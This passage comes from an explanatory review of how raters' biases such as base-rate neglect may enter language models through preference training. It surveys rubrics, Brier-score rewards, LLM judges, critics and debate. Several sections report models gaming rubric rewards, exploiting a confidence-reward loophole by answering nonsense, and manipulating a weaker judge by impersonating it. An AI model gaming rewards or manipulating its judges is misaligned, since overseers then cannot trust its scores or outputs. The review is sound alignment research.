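The researchers suggest that Qwen's developers rewarded truthfulness more while Llama's rewarded helpfulness, but they did not test this. A preference shared by all raters probably doesn't explain the results, because it should push every model family in the same direction. However, optimism is different from a preference for stories, and a chatbot could tell more stories without becoming more optimistic.

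The idea that human feedback gives models human biases dates back to at least 2023, when *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues) examined three biases, including the certainty effect. Most people prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, but when both chances are quadrupled, to 80% and 100%, many switch to the certain $3,000. The paper measured how much more often a model chose the $3,000 when it was certain, on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (maximum bias).

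OpenAI's original GPT-3 scored 0.00, a version trained to follow instructions 0.24, and a later version that also had RLHF 0.67. OpenAI had not published exactly how the versions differed, so these scores are weaker evidence against RLHF than they appear. Instruction training also raised a Mistral model's score from 0.03 to 0.29. The three biases tested did not include base-rate neglect.

The follow-up, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025), traced such biases mainly to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The researchers trained two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own set of instructions and on the other's. They repeated the training three times with different random settings and measured 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models trained on the same instructions.

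But the grouping was loose. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups, grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.10 and grouping them by instruction training scored 0.03. Some biases also appeared only after instruction training. Before it, for example, OLMo showed no tendency to judge invalid arguments by whether their conclusions were believable. Pretraining may therefore leave a model with tendencies that later training brings out.

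This experiment trained models to imitate example answers, and its main part used no preference labels, so it doesn't show how much raters' choices matter. But the same kind of swap would help explain the OptimismBench results, because Qwen and Llama differ in both pretraining and post-training. Giving each model the other's post-training would show whether the direction of the change depends on the pretrained model or the post-training.

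More recent evidence suggests that post-training can remove human errors as well as add them. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict the responses of 208,021 people in psychology experiments. Post-trained versions of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 did worse than the original models in almost every comparison. The average gap was small, but it grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, and reasoning tasks showed some of the largest gaps.

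Binz and colleagues suggest that models absorb human shortcuts from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. That would fit the good results on base-rate problems. But a model can also become less human-like by making new kinds of mistakes, and the study did not examine base-rate neglect separately.

### Forecasting a trend that breaks

More capable models can still give too much weight to the case in front of them. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested models on forecasting series of numbers that grow faster and faster and may then collapse, such as infections in an epidemic. A forecaster needs to consider how often such growth lasts. The paper scored each model's whole range of predictions, so a forecast lost points for treating absurdly high values as likely.

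For simulated epidemics, more capable models made worse forecasts, with a correlation of −0.62 between general ability and forecasting score. They detected the accelerating growth but extended it too far. When the series grew in a straight line before falling, more capable models did better (+0.61). The problem with accelerating growth also appeared in real data on measles, house prices and hyperinflation.

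Models often failed to use relevant knowledge in their forecasts. When asked directly about the hyperinflation episodes, they correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases. Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning about Brazilian prices included the possibility that a currency reform might stabilise them, but its forecasts still followed the trend, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high.

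To separate the effects of size and post-training, Merrill and colleagues compared two sizes of Llama 3.1 before and after post-training. Post-training increased the error at least tenfold in 41% of the simulated epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. It had no comparable effect on the straight-line series.

This resembles base-rate neglect, because the models followed the details of one case and gave too little weight to how such cases usually end. But most of the forecasts started from unlabelled numbers, so there was no story to mislead the models. Telling them what the numbers meant sometimes helped. With the COVID-19 data, the more capable models forecast better than the less capable ones once they were given just the country and the start date.

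### What raters may have contributed

Post-training can greatly change a model's probability judgements, but it includes many steps besides training on raters' choices, and we can't tell from these studies how much each step contributes. Merrill and colleagues state that their Llama comparison combines RLHF with other steps.

Bini and colleagues come closest to blaming human feedback. On six questions about preferences, such as whether to accept a gamble, newer and larger models answered more like people, even as their answers to questions about beliefs became more rational. They conjecture that RLHF explains the first trend and that more data and computing power explain the second. But the older and smaller models were also trained with RLHF, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

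*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested 38 models on 383 logic problems designed to trigger known human fallacies. The higher a model's rating from Chatbot Arena's voters, the larger the share of its errors that matched those fallacies. Voters might be rewarding human-like mistakes, but the share can also rise while the number of such mistakes falls. For example, if a weak model makes 100 errors, 40 of them human-like, and a strong one makes 50, 30 of them human-like, the share rises from 40% to 60%.

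Good performance on base-rate problems doesn't rule out a rater preference for narrative explanations either. Training on mathematics rewards a model for calculating 9%, whatever raters prefer, and could hide or reverse an effect of their labels. Models also answer these problems with a number or a choice between fixed options, whereas raters usually judge whole answers.

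## Which instructions, rubrics and scoring rules would reward the correct answer?

A developer who wants "about 9%" to score higher than the strain story in the screening example could change how raters compare the two answers, or discard labels from unreliable raters. The developer could also replace the raters' overall choice with a checklist of criteria, or with a comparison of each answer to what later happened to the patient. Researchers have tried versions of all four on AI answers, though apparently never on a choice between a causal story and a base-rate answer.

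### Judging the number before the story

A rater who has read the whole strain story may already be persuaded by it. Asking for a separate accuracy score doesn't solve this, because Hosking and colleagues' raters missed most of the factual errors in assertive texts even though they were looking for errors. It might work better if the developer first showed only the two conclusions, "probably ill" and "about 9%", and asked which is right, then showed the full answers and asked which the rater prefers.

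In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the first step. They showed 19 undergraduates a language model's answers to competition mathematics problems and asked whether each answer was correct. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer, and 80.9% when they also saw the model's explanation. There were about 150 judgements in each condition, so the gap is about four judgements, too few to show that explanations did harm. The explanations evidently gave little help to students who could already do the mathematics.

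Hiding the explanation could make raters less accurate if they can't work out the answer themselves. Three small LLMs that had to judge without reasoning first were right 55% of the time when they saw only the answers and 85% of the time when they also saw explanations. Many raters probably can't work out the screening problem on their own either.

Zhu and colleagues also found that rewriting explanations in another style did not help LLM raters catch errors, but adding outside information, such as a fact-check result, did. Preference training seemed to make one small model's errors harder to catch. On school mathematics problems, the LLM raters accepted some of the model's wrong answers when they saw no explanation. Reading the explanation led them to catch 72% of these errors before the model was trained with direct preference optimization and 60% afterward.

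Asking raters for an early verdict on accuracy should add little time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters who also marked the passages they liked and disliked took 455 seconds per pair, 9% longer than when they only chose between the two responses. Asking raters to explain their reasons aloud takes much longer. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a verdict took just under a minute, and the spoken reasoning added about five minutes.

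The developer must still decide what to do when the two verdicts conflict. If they were averaged, an appealing style could offset an error. A safer rule would use the second verdict only when the rater judged both conclusions equally accurate, as she should with the counted story and the bare figure.

### A worked answer, more time or better training

A rater who can't do the calculation could compare each answer with an expert's. The best evidence for this comes from an LLM judge. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small model on health questions and tested it on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with physician-written marking criteria. When the judge simply scored each training answer from 1 to 10, the trained model got 23.9%. When the judge could see a reference answer, the model got 31.7%.

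Reference answers take expert time to write, and they help only if the judge accepts them. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with different ones and found that LLM judges often failed to follow a reference that conflicted with what they already knew. Resisting those references is not a serious fault, since they were wrong, but a human rater who believes that a positive test means illness might resist a correct one. The psychological experiments suggest that a reference worked out in counts would be easier to accept.

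Giving raters more time looks less promising. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked 300 people's mouse movements as they read and compared pairs of answers. Re-reading an answer was associated with higher agreement between raters, but spending longer was associated with lower agreement, perhaps because people slowed down on hard choices. Higher agreement also doesn't establish that raters chose the correct answer.

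The reading patterns still suggest two easy changes. People went back to the question in only 26% of trials, so a developer could repeat the question's figures beside the answers. People also tended to skip the ends of answers, so the developer could ask for conclusions to come first. Both changes apply to the screening example, where the base rate is in the question and "about 9%" appears only in the last sentence of the counted story.

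Statistical training has better support. In a study by Feufel and colleagues, an hour of training nearly doubled the share of medical students who solved a problem stated in probabilities. Developers already train raters for other purposes. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), each of 16 raters had to match the researchers' choices on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs before starting work. But a general test like this can miss a specific weakness. If four of the 20 pairs depended on a base rate, a rater could get all four wrong and still pass.

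Incentives and stricter instructions have had mixed results. Modest payments reduced errors on the Linda problem in Charness and colleagues' experiment, but *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference to how well people checked AI suggestions. It also found that people with a more negative attitude to AI were more accurate. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators kept rewarding dense answers with many references, even when the references were doubtful, and a more analytical round of scoring did not remove their errors.

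### Whose labels to keep

Some raters may have no settled view for instructions or rubrics to improve. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many labels don't record a stable preference. In the PRISM dataset, one rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The typical rater's scores for two nearly identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points more than half the time.

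The suggested remedy depends on why a label is unreliable. If raters have no opinion, developers should exclude their labels or give them less weight. If raters make up an opinion from whatever the wording brings to mind, developers need better questions. If raters misread the task, developers need clearer instructions or better screening. Labels that pass these checks are suitable for training.

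Filtering out inconsistent raters can change the results considerably. In PluriHarms, a dataset of human ratings of how harmful chatbot requests are, dropping the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm ratings 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent ratings therefore skewed low and would not have averaged out. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model, and harm ratings may behave differently from choices between answers.

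A rater can also be consistently wrong. Suppose the patient's question appears twice, once with a base rate of 1% and once with 50%. The chance that she is ill rises from 9% to 91%, so a good rater should reject "you are probably ill" the first time and accept it the second. A filter that simply flagged raters for giving different verdicts on similar questions would flag the good rater and keep one who accepted the conclusion both times. In part of their analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues avoid this problem by first working out which of two similar requests deserves the higher rating. A developer could do the same with questions that differ only in their base rates. The extra ratings would cost money, but a small set of pairs might be enough to identify raters who ignore base rates.

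Consistency checks would also miss a pressure that affects most raters in the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that strained raters come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort, as the strain story does in its first sentence. In one of their numerical examples, strain affects 20% of labels and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose a particular kind of answer. An even split then becomes 53% to 47%, a lead of 0.12 Bradley–Terry points. Ideal fine-tuning with the penalty strength of 0.1 used earlier for stories would multiply the odds of that kind of answer by 3.3.

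The proposed audit checks whether preferences drift during a working session, after a run of distressing conversations, or when the developer changes the instructions. The strongest tests need a record of who made each choice and what that person had read before, which outsiders rarely have. Most of the evidence that such work causes strain comes from content moderators and safety labellers, not from people who compare answers.

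### A rubric for the positive test

A rubric makes the developer decide in advance how much each quality of an answer should count. The reward is usually:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

The table shows a possible rubric for the screening question, with equal weights, and how the three sample answers would score.

| Criterion | Strain story | Bare figure | Counted story |
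|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Names the reference group (people who take this test) | No | No | Yes |
| 2. Gives that group's base rate (1%) | No | No | Yes |
| 3. Gives a chance above the base rate, because the test was positive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Never makes two things together more probable than one of them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Doesn't claim that the illness explains her tiredness just because the two occur together | No | Yes | Yes |
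| Score | 40% | 60% | 100% |

The scores put the answers in a sensible order, but the strain story gets its marks too easily. It meets the third criterion because "probably ill" implies a probability above 1%, although that probability is far too high. It meets the fourth because it gives no probabilities that could break the rule. Adding the sentence "Only 1% of people who take this test have the disease, but your symptoms fit" would make it meet the first two as well. The answer would still be wrong, but it would score 80%, which is higher than the score for the correct bare figure.

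One fix is to add a sixth criterion that asks for a chance of about 9%. With equal weights, this only produces a tie between the altered strain story and the bare figure. Giving the new criterion a larger weight separates them. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1 and optional ones 0.3. The third column below uses these weights, treating the correct figure as essential and everything else as optional. The last column scores the criteria in groups instead. An answer gets credit for the estimate only if it meets all of criteria 1, 2, 3 and 6, and for the explanation only if it meets both 4 and 5.

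| Answer | Correct figure added, equal weights | Correct figure essential | Grouped criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strain story | 33% | 24% | 0% |
| Strain story that quotes the 1% | 67% | 48% | 0% |
| Bare figure | 67% | 76% | 33% |
| Counted story | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The bare figure is correct, but it scores badly in the last column for its form, because it shows no working. Without the first two criteria, grouping would give both correct answers 100% and both versions of the strain story 0%.

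Training on rubrics can work well. In Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench test, a model trained with rubrics written for each question scored 35.9%, compared with 31.7% for a model trained with a judge that had a reference answer. The LLM that wrote the rubrics had also seen reference answers, and when it wrote them without seeing any, the score was 32.0%. HealthBench also uses rubrics to mark answers, which may favour this kind of training, but rubric training also did better than plain scoring on multiple-choice science questions.

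A fixed list of general criteria did worse than rubrics written for each question. Someone would therefore have to adapt the five criteria above to each question and choose the right reference group. For a new restaurant, that could be all new businesses, all restaurants or restaurants on the same street.

Rubrics don't necessarily help human experts. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers evaluated legal work that an AI model had produced at three intended levels of quality. When they compared two pieces directly, they picked the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time. When they scored pieces with rubrics written by legal experts, the one meant to be better scored higher only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Scoring with a rubric also took a median of 4.7 minutes, compared with 1.9 for a direct choice.

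However, the better pieces were usually longer. Yang and colleagues used a follow-up that reversed the lengths to estimate that about two-thirds of the direct choices' advantage over chance was associated with length. Removing that part would leave about 56%, close to the rubrics' result, although length may have affected the rubric scores as well. "Quality" here also covered depth, nuance and willingness to take a position, as well as correctness. The study is a good reason to test a rubric before replacing raters' choices with it, but it doesn't show that direct choices are a better way to detect a neglected base rate.

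### How models game a rubric

The strain story that quotes the 1% and then ignores it is an invented example, but trained models do something similar. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model on medical rubrics with the usual weighted sum. The model's score on detailed criteria like those used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1. On criteria written by physicians and kept out of training, it fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the model wrote more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case.

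The cause seems to be that answers can make up for missing hard criteria by meeting easy ones. Before any training, the researchers edited answers to 300 clinical cases to test how the rubric's scores changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Shortening the trained model's answers by 42% did not restore the lost quality, but grouping the same criteria so that they had to be met together recovered about a third of it.

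The researchers' full method also adds to each group a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. This raised the trained model's score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8 and kept the gains on the detailed criteria, but the untrained model scored 54.1 on the physicians' criteria. An LLM assigned all these scores. The damage also depended on the subject, since two LLM judges that were given no rubric preferred the trained model in writing and dialogue.

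In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways this happens. In the first, the judge credits an answer with meeting a criterion that it doesn't meet. When a weak LLM judge supplied the rewards for medical questions, three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was to accept an answer that met only one part of a criterion with several parts. Grouped criteria can lead to this mistake because the judge has to confirm several things at once.

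In the second case, the judge applies the rubric correctly, but the rubric leaves out something important. Three leading models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

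Mahmoud and colleagues point out that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to checking that statements were true or that the answer avoided something. They don't prove that this imbalance caused the decline, but it would produce answers like the altered strain story, which mentions the base rate but reaches the wrong conclusion.

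*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in a rubric before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the model does not keep training on the same list. For the screening question, dropping the criterion for the correct figure would be unwise.

### Scoring the number against the outcome

Someone must know that 9% is right before a rubric can ask for it. A developer who waits to see what happens doesn't need to know. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability, q, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

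penalty = (q − outcome)²

If a patient's true chance of being ill is 9%, the expected penalties for the two answers are:

saying 9%: 0.09 × (0.09 − 1)² + 0.91 × (0.09 − 0)² ≈ 0.08

saying 90%: 0.09 × (0.90 − 1)² + 0.91 × (0.90 − 0)² ≈ 0.74

If an event has true chance p and someone states q, the expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Nobody can avoid the first term, because it comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the best policy is to state one's true belief, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. This holds on average, but a wrong answer can score better in a single case. For a patient who turns out to be ill, saying 90% earns a penalty of 0.01 and saying 9% earns 0.83, even if 9% was the true chance.

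A proper scoring rule rewards more than calibration. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) points out that a model can have a calibration error of zero by giving the base rate every time, without using any other evidence. The table compares three ways of advising everyone who takes the screening test.

| Method | Stated chance after a positive test | Stated chance after a negative test | Average Brier penalty |
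|---|---|---|---|
| Gives only the base rate | 1% | 1% | 0.0099 |
| Combines the base rate with the test | 9% | 0.1% | 0.0092 |
| Neglects the base rate after a positive test | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0733 |

Neglecting the base rate makes the score much worse, but adding the test result to the base rate improves it by only 7%. For a rare disease, a model can therefore get a very good score while learning almost nothing about individual patients. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) makes the same point about 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and compares each model with a forecast that uses only the base rate.

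Researchers have trained models on this score. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter model takes in text about an event and outputs a probability. Once the outcome is known, the model's reward is the negative of its Brier penalty. One version of the training gives an unreadable answer a penalty of 0.25, the same as an answer of 50% gets whatever the outcome. The strain story would need a similar rule because "probably ill" contains no number.

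*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that a 14-billion-parameter model trained with proper scoring rules matched the accuracy of larger leading models and was better calibrated. It also warns that real outcomes arrive slowly, and that if developers use past events instead, the model's pretraining data may already include the outcomes.

### When the model chooses its own answer

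A chatbot that answers a question and then states its confidence can choose what to answer, whereas a forecaster can't change the event it is forecasting. If the chatbot is scored only by the Brier penalty, it can avoid any penalty by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence. Its expected penalty is higher, at 0.24, if it gives an answer with a 60% chance of being right and honestly states 60% confidence.

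Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close this loophole by adding a point for a correct answer:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a model states its true chance of being right, p, its expected score is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so deliberately giving a worse answer would lower the model's expected score.

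Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that the loophole stays closed only if the Brier penalty has no more weight than the point for correctness. With double the weight, an answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn 0.30 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12 on average, less than the zero for deliberate nonsense. They also found that models trained with badly designed rewards exploit such loopholes on some questions.

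Damani and colleagues compared their reward with ordinary training for correctness on questions that require combining facts from several passages. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03 with their reward and 0.37 with ordinary training, while accuracy was almost the same (62.1% and 63.0%, respectively). On six other sets of questions, the original model's gap was 0.40. Ordinary training raised it to 0.46, and the new reward lowered it to 0.21.

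A similar combination helped with forecasts in which the model has to name an outcome and estimate its probability. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 50,000 such questions. The Brier score alone did little to reward finding the right answer to a hard question, because a correct guess made with low confidence barely changed the score. Adding a point for each correct answer produced more correct forecasts without worsening the Brier score.

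None of these experiments tested base-rate neglect separately. A model that learns to state its confidence honestly might still give too little weight to base rates, although the score would penalise it whenever this led to a bad estimate.

### Questions without an outcome

A follow-up examination can show whether the tired patient is ill. Even in this case, the data would be incomplete if doctors examined only people who tested positive, because they would not find the illnesses that the test missed.

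Many questions about single cases can't be settled by any later outcome. A parent might ask whether a child is doing badly at school because of a new teacher. Next year's marks could test a forecast, but they can't show how the child would have done with the old teacher. Even a large experiment would show only how much teachers matter on average. The developer has to rely on raters, reference answers or rubrics for such questions, which are also the ones where a good story is hardest to disprove.

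A correct number can also come with a false story. A chatbot might tell the patient that her chance of being ill is about 9% and that overwork has caused a disease that is only now developing. She might leave her job because of that explanation. The Brier score would be the same as for the story told in counts, so training on it would not discourage the false explanation.

A developer could score the explanation separately. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes rubrics that penalise spurious steps in mathematical reasoning that a right-or-wrong reward would accept. It also reports that using checkable rewards for some questions and rubrics for others worked better than using either alone. For the patient's question, a developer could use the Brier score to grade the 9% and the fifth criterion to grade what the answer says about her tiredness.

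## Can AI judges and critics correct biased labels?

Current models solve most textbook base-rate problems, so a model might detect the error in the strain story when a rater misses it. A developer could use this ability most directly by letting raters choose as usual and then discounting the labels that look biased. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*.

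### Giving suspect labels less weight

In their method, an LLM judge reads the question, the two answers and the rater's choice. It estimates the probability, D, that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. A formula turns this estimate into a weight between 0 and 1:

weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (t − D)))

On their larger dataset, Horter and colleagues set t to 0.4 and k to 30, which makes the switch abrupt. A label with D = 0.3 gets a weight of 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05. The weight then multiplies the difference in scores inside the Bradley–Terry formula:

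P(chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−weight × (score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer)))

With a weight of 0.1, a two-point lead gives a response only a 55% chance of being chosen, instead of the usual 88%. The reward model therefore treats a suspect label as nearly a guess and learns little from it.

Suppose four raters compare the strain story with "about 9%", and three choose the strain story. The reward model starts with equal scores, so it gives each answer a 0.5 probability of being chosen. Each label then raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's, with a strength of weight × (1 − 0.5). The last column shows where the scores would settle if the reward model had only these four labels.

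| Weights | Pull towards the strain story | Pull towards "about 9%" | Final lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for every label | 3 × 1 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | Strain story, by 1.1 points |
| 0.1 for biased labels, 0.9 for the correct one | 3 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | "About 9%", by 1.7 points |

The judge has to be confident as well as right. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the pulls would be 0.45 and 0.35, and the reward model would still learn to prefer the strain story. The method can strengthen a minority of correct labels, but if all four raters had chosen the strain story, no label would pull the other way, and low weights would only slow the reward model's learning of that preference.

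To test the method, Horter and colleagues took multiple-choice questions that psychologists and AI researchers had written to provoke cognitive biases. They paired the correct answer to each question with a biased one, and usually created three labels that favored the biased answer and one that favored the correct answer. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to fine-tune a small language model, Mistral 7B. The table shows the share of 2,900 new questions that Mistral 7B then answered correctly.

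| Biased labels for each correct one | Correct with a fixed weight | Correct with adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the model answered 42.4% correctly. In the fixed-weight result (middle row), training clearly amplified the bias, since the trained model almost never gave the correct answer even though only 75% of the labels favoured the biased one.

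The benefit depended on whether the judge could recognise the bias. Adjusting the weights raised accuracy by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias that the judge identified more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four kinds on which it was close to guessing. The judge also had help from 20 labelled examples of each bias, which Horter and colleagues used to find the kinds on which its verdicts tended to be backwards and reverse those verdicts.

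Base-rate neglect and the conjunction fallacy appear in a smaller dataset of 205 questions about eight biases. A stronger judge, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, recognised the biased answer in 98% of the answer pairs. The model trained with adjusted weights answered 49.2% of the test questions correctly, compared with about 10% for the fixed-weight version. But the test had only 21 questions, two or three for each bias, and the improvement over the untrained model was not statistically significant. Horter and colleagues name only anchoring (relying too much on the first piece of information) as common to both datasets, so the stronger results from the larger dataset probably don't cover base rates.

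The researchers simulated all the labels and decided how many would be biased, so the experiment tests a way to correct bias but can't show whether human raters are biased. The models also answered only "A" or "B", so their answers contained no stories. If they had, the judge would have needed to distinguish the strain story from the counted story. A judge that discounted every label favouring a story would also discount correct labels that favour the counted story over the bare figure.

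Having the judge look at the rater's choice as well as the question also matters. When Horter and colleagues based the weights only on how likely a question was to provoke bias, accuracy on the small dataset was 9.4%, no better than with a fixed weight. That version discounts every rater on a hard question, including the few who got it right.

### Pointing out errors before the rater chooses

A developer could instead help raters avoid the error. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, described CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to critique code. Contractors inserted bugs into programs and then rated critiques of those programs, so they knew what a good critique should mention. On code with ChatGPT's own errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

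CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless", even though most of those tasks did not involve code. But it sometimes invented bugs, and longer critiques contained more of them. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, and reported fewer invented ones.

Newer critics still make false objections. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Three AI reviewers raised more significant issues than the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. But 92.3% of the top-rated humans' points were correct, and the AI reviewers' rates were 6 to 10 percentage points lower. A false objection could especially harm a correct statistical answer. If a critic objected that "about 9%" ignores the patient's symptoms, a rater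 who already thought she was ill would probably agree.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compared an AI fact-checker with human raters at marking 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's answers as accurate or inaccurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least sure, a majority vote of raters was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

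The researchers then showed raters different parts of the AI fact-checker's output for the uncertain sentences. Raters who saw its reasoning and verdict did much better when the AI was right and significantly worse when it was wrong. Showing only search results and quotations worked best. It raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. With this help, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy. Showing raters one argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate did not help.

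For the screening question, the AI could show raters the 1% base rate and the counts for 1,000 people beside the two answers, without a verdict, much as it showed quotations for facts. This might help less than the quotations did, because raters have to reason from the figures. The benefit may also fade. In a later round, after practice had made the raters more accurate, the quotations no longer helped, and the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate.

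A good objection also doesn't help a judge who doesn't check it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker LLMs judge stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. Adding a critic improved the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge tested the critic's claims. In the unsuccessful pairings, judges tended to repeat the critic's claims without testing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the method is simple to try, since a single critique gave most of the benefit and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

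### Letting two models argue

A rater comparing two answers sees rival conclusions, but neither answer addresses the other's mistakes. In a debate, two copies of a model defend opposing answers and attack each other's arguments before a judge decides. Proponents hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about the topic. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for one answer, which is more like an ordinary chatbot's explanation, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that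 could easily be due to chance.

So debate helped people abandon a mistaken belief, as a rater who trusts the positive test would need to do. But 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and corresponds to a Bradley–Terry lead of only 0.3 points for the correct answer. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy after the debate to 65.3%. Among LLM judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that fall could be due to chance.

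Debaters can also exploit the biases that debate is supposed to correct. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, one side used rhetoric designed to trigger a known bias. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right, and only 30% of people could say which side had used the rhetoric. The study included only debates in which the rhetoric had swayed at least one LLM, so the effect might be smaller in a typical debate.

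Judges were right more often when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63% against 41%). But the speaking order was the same in every version of a story, and there were only four stories, so some of this gap may come from easier cases. People who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, against 46% for the others. They may just have read more carefully, but it would be worth testing whether pointing raters to the base rate also improves their accuracy.

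Of these experiments, the closest to a statistical question used debate to train a model on mathematics problems. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for convincing a weaker LLM judge that its solutions were correct. Without a critic, the model learned to manipulate the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained commentary impersonating the judge or a critic. The judge became worse at recognising correct answers, and the model's accuracy peaked and then fell.

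In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on correct answers, and it did not collapse afterwards. That stability matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer who has no correct answers to check against can't tell when to stop training.

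Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critic's length to make this work. In early trials without a limit, the critic won almost every case with long critiques, which the judge favoured. Showing the judge two solutions at once, as in a preference comparison, made the manipulation worse, since the judge chose partly on qualities other than correctness. Mathematics gives a critic definite steps to challenge, and the researchers warn that plausible arguments may be much harder to tell from sound ones when a question has no checkable answer.

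### Replacing the rater

A developer could also replace raters with LLM judges. DSArena's judges favoured the more correct statistical report more often than its users did, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet condemned a person for sound statistical reasoning. A model that can solve a problem may still reward the wrong qualities when it judges someone else's answer.

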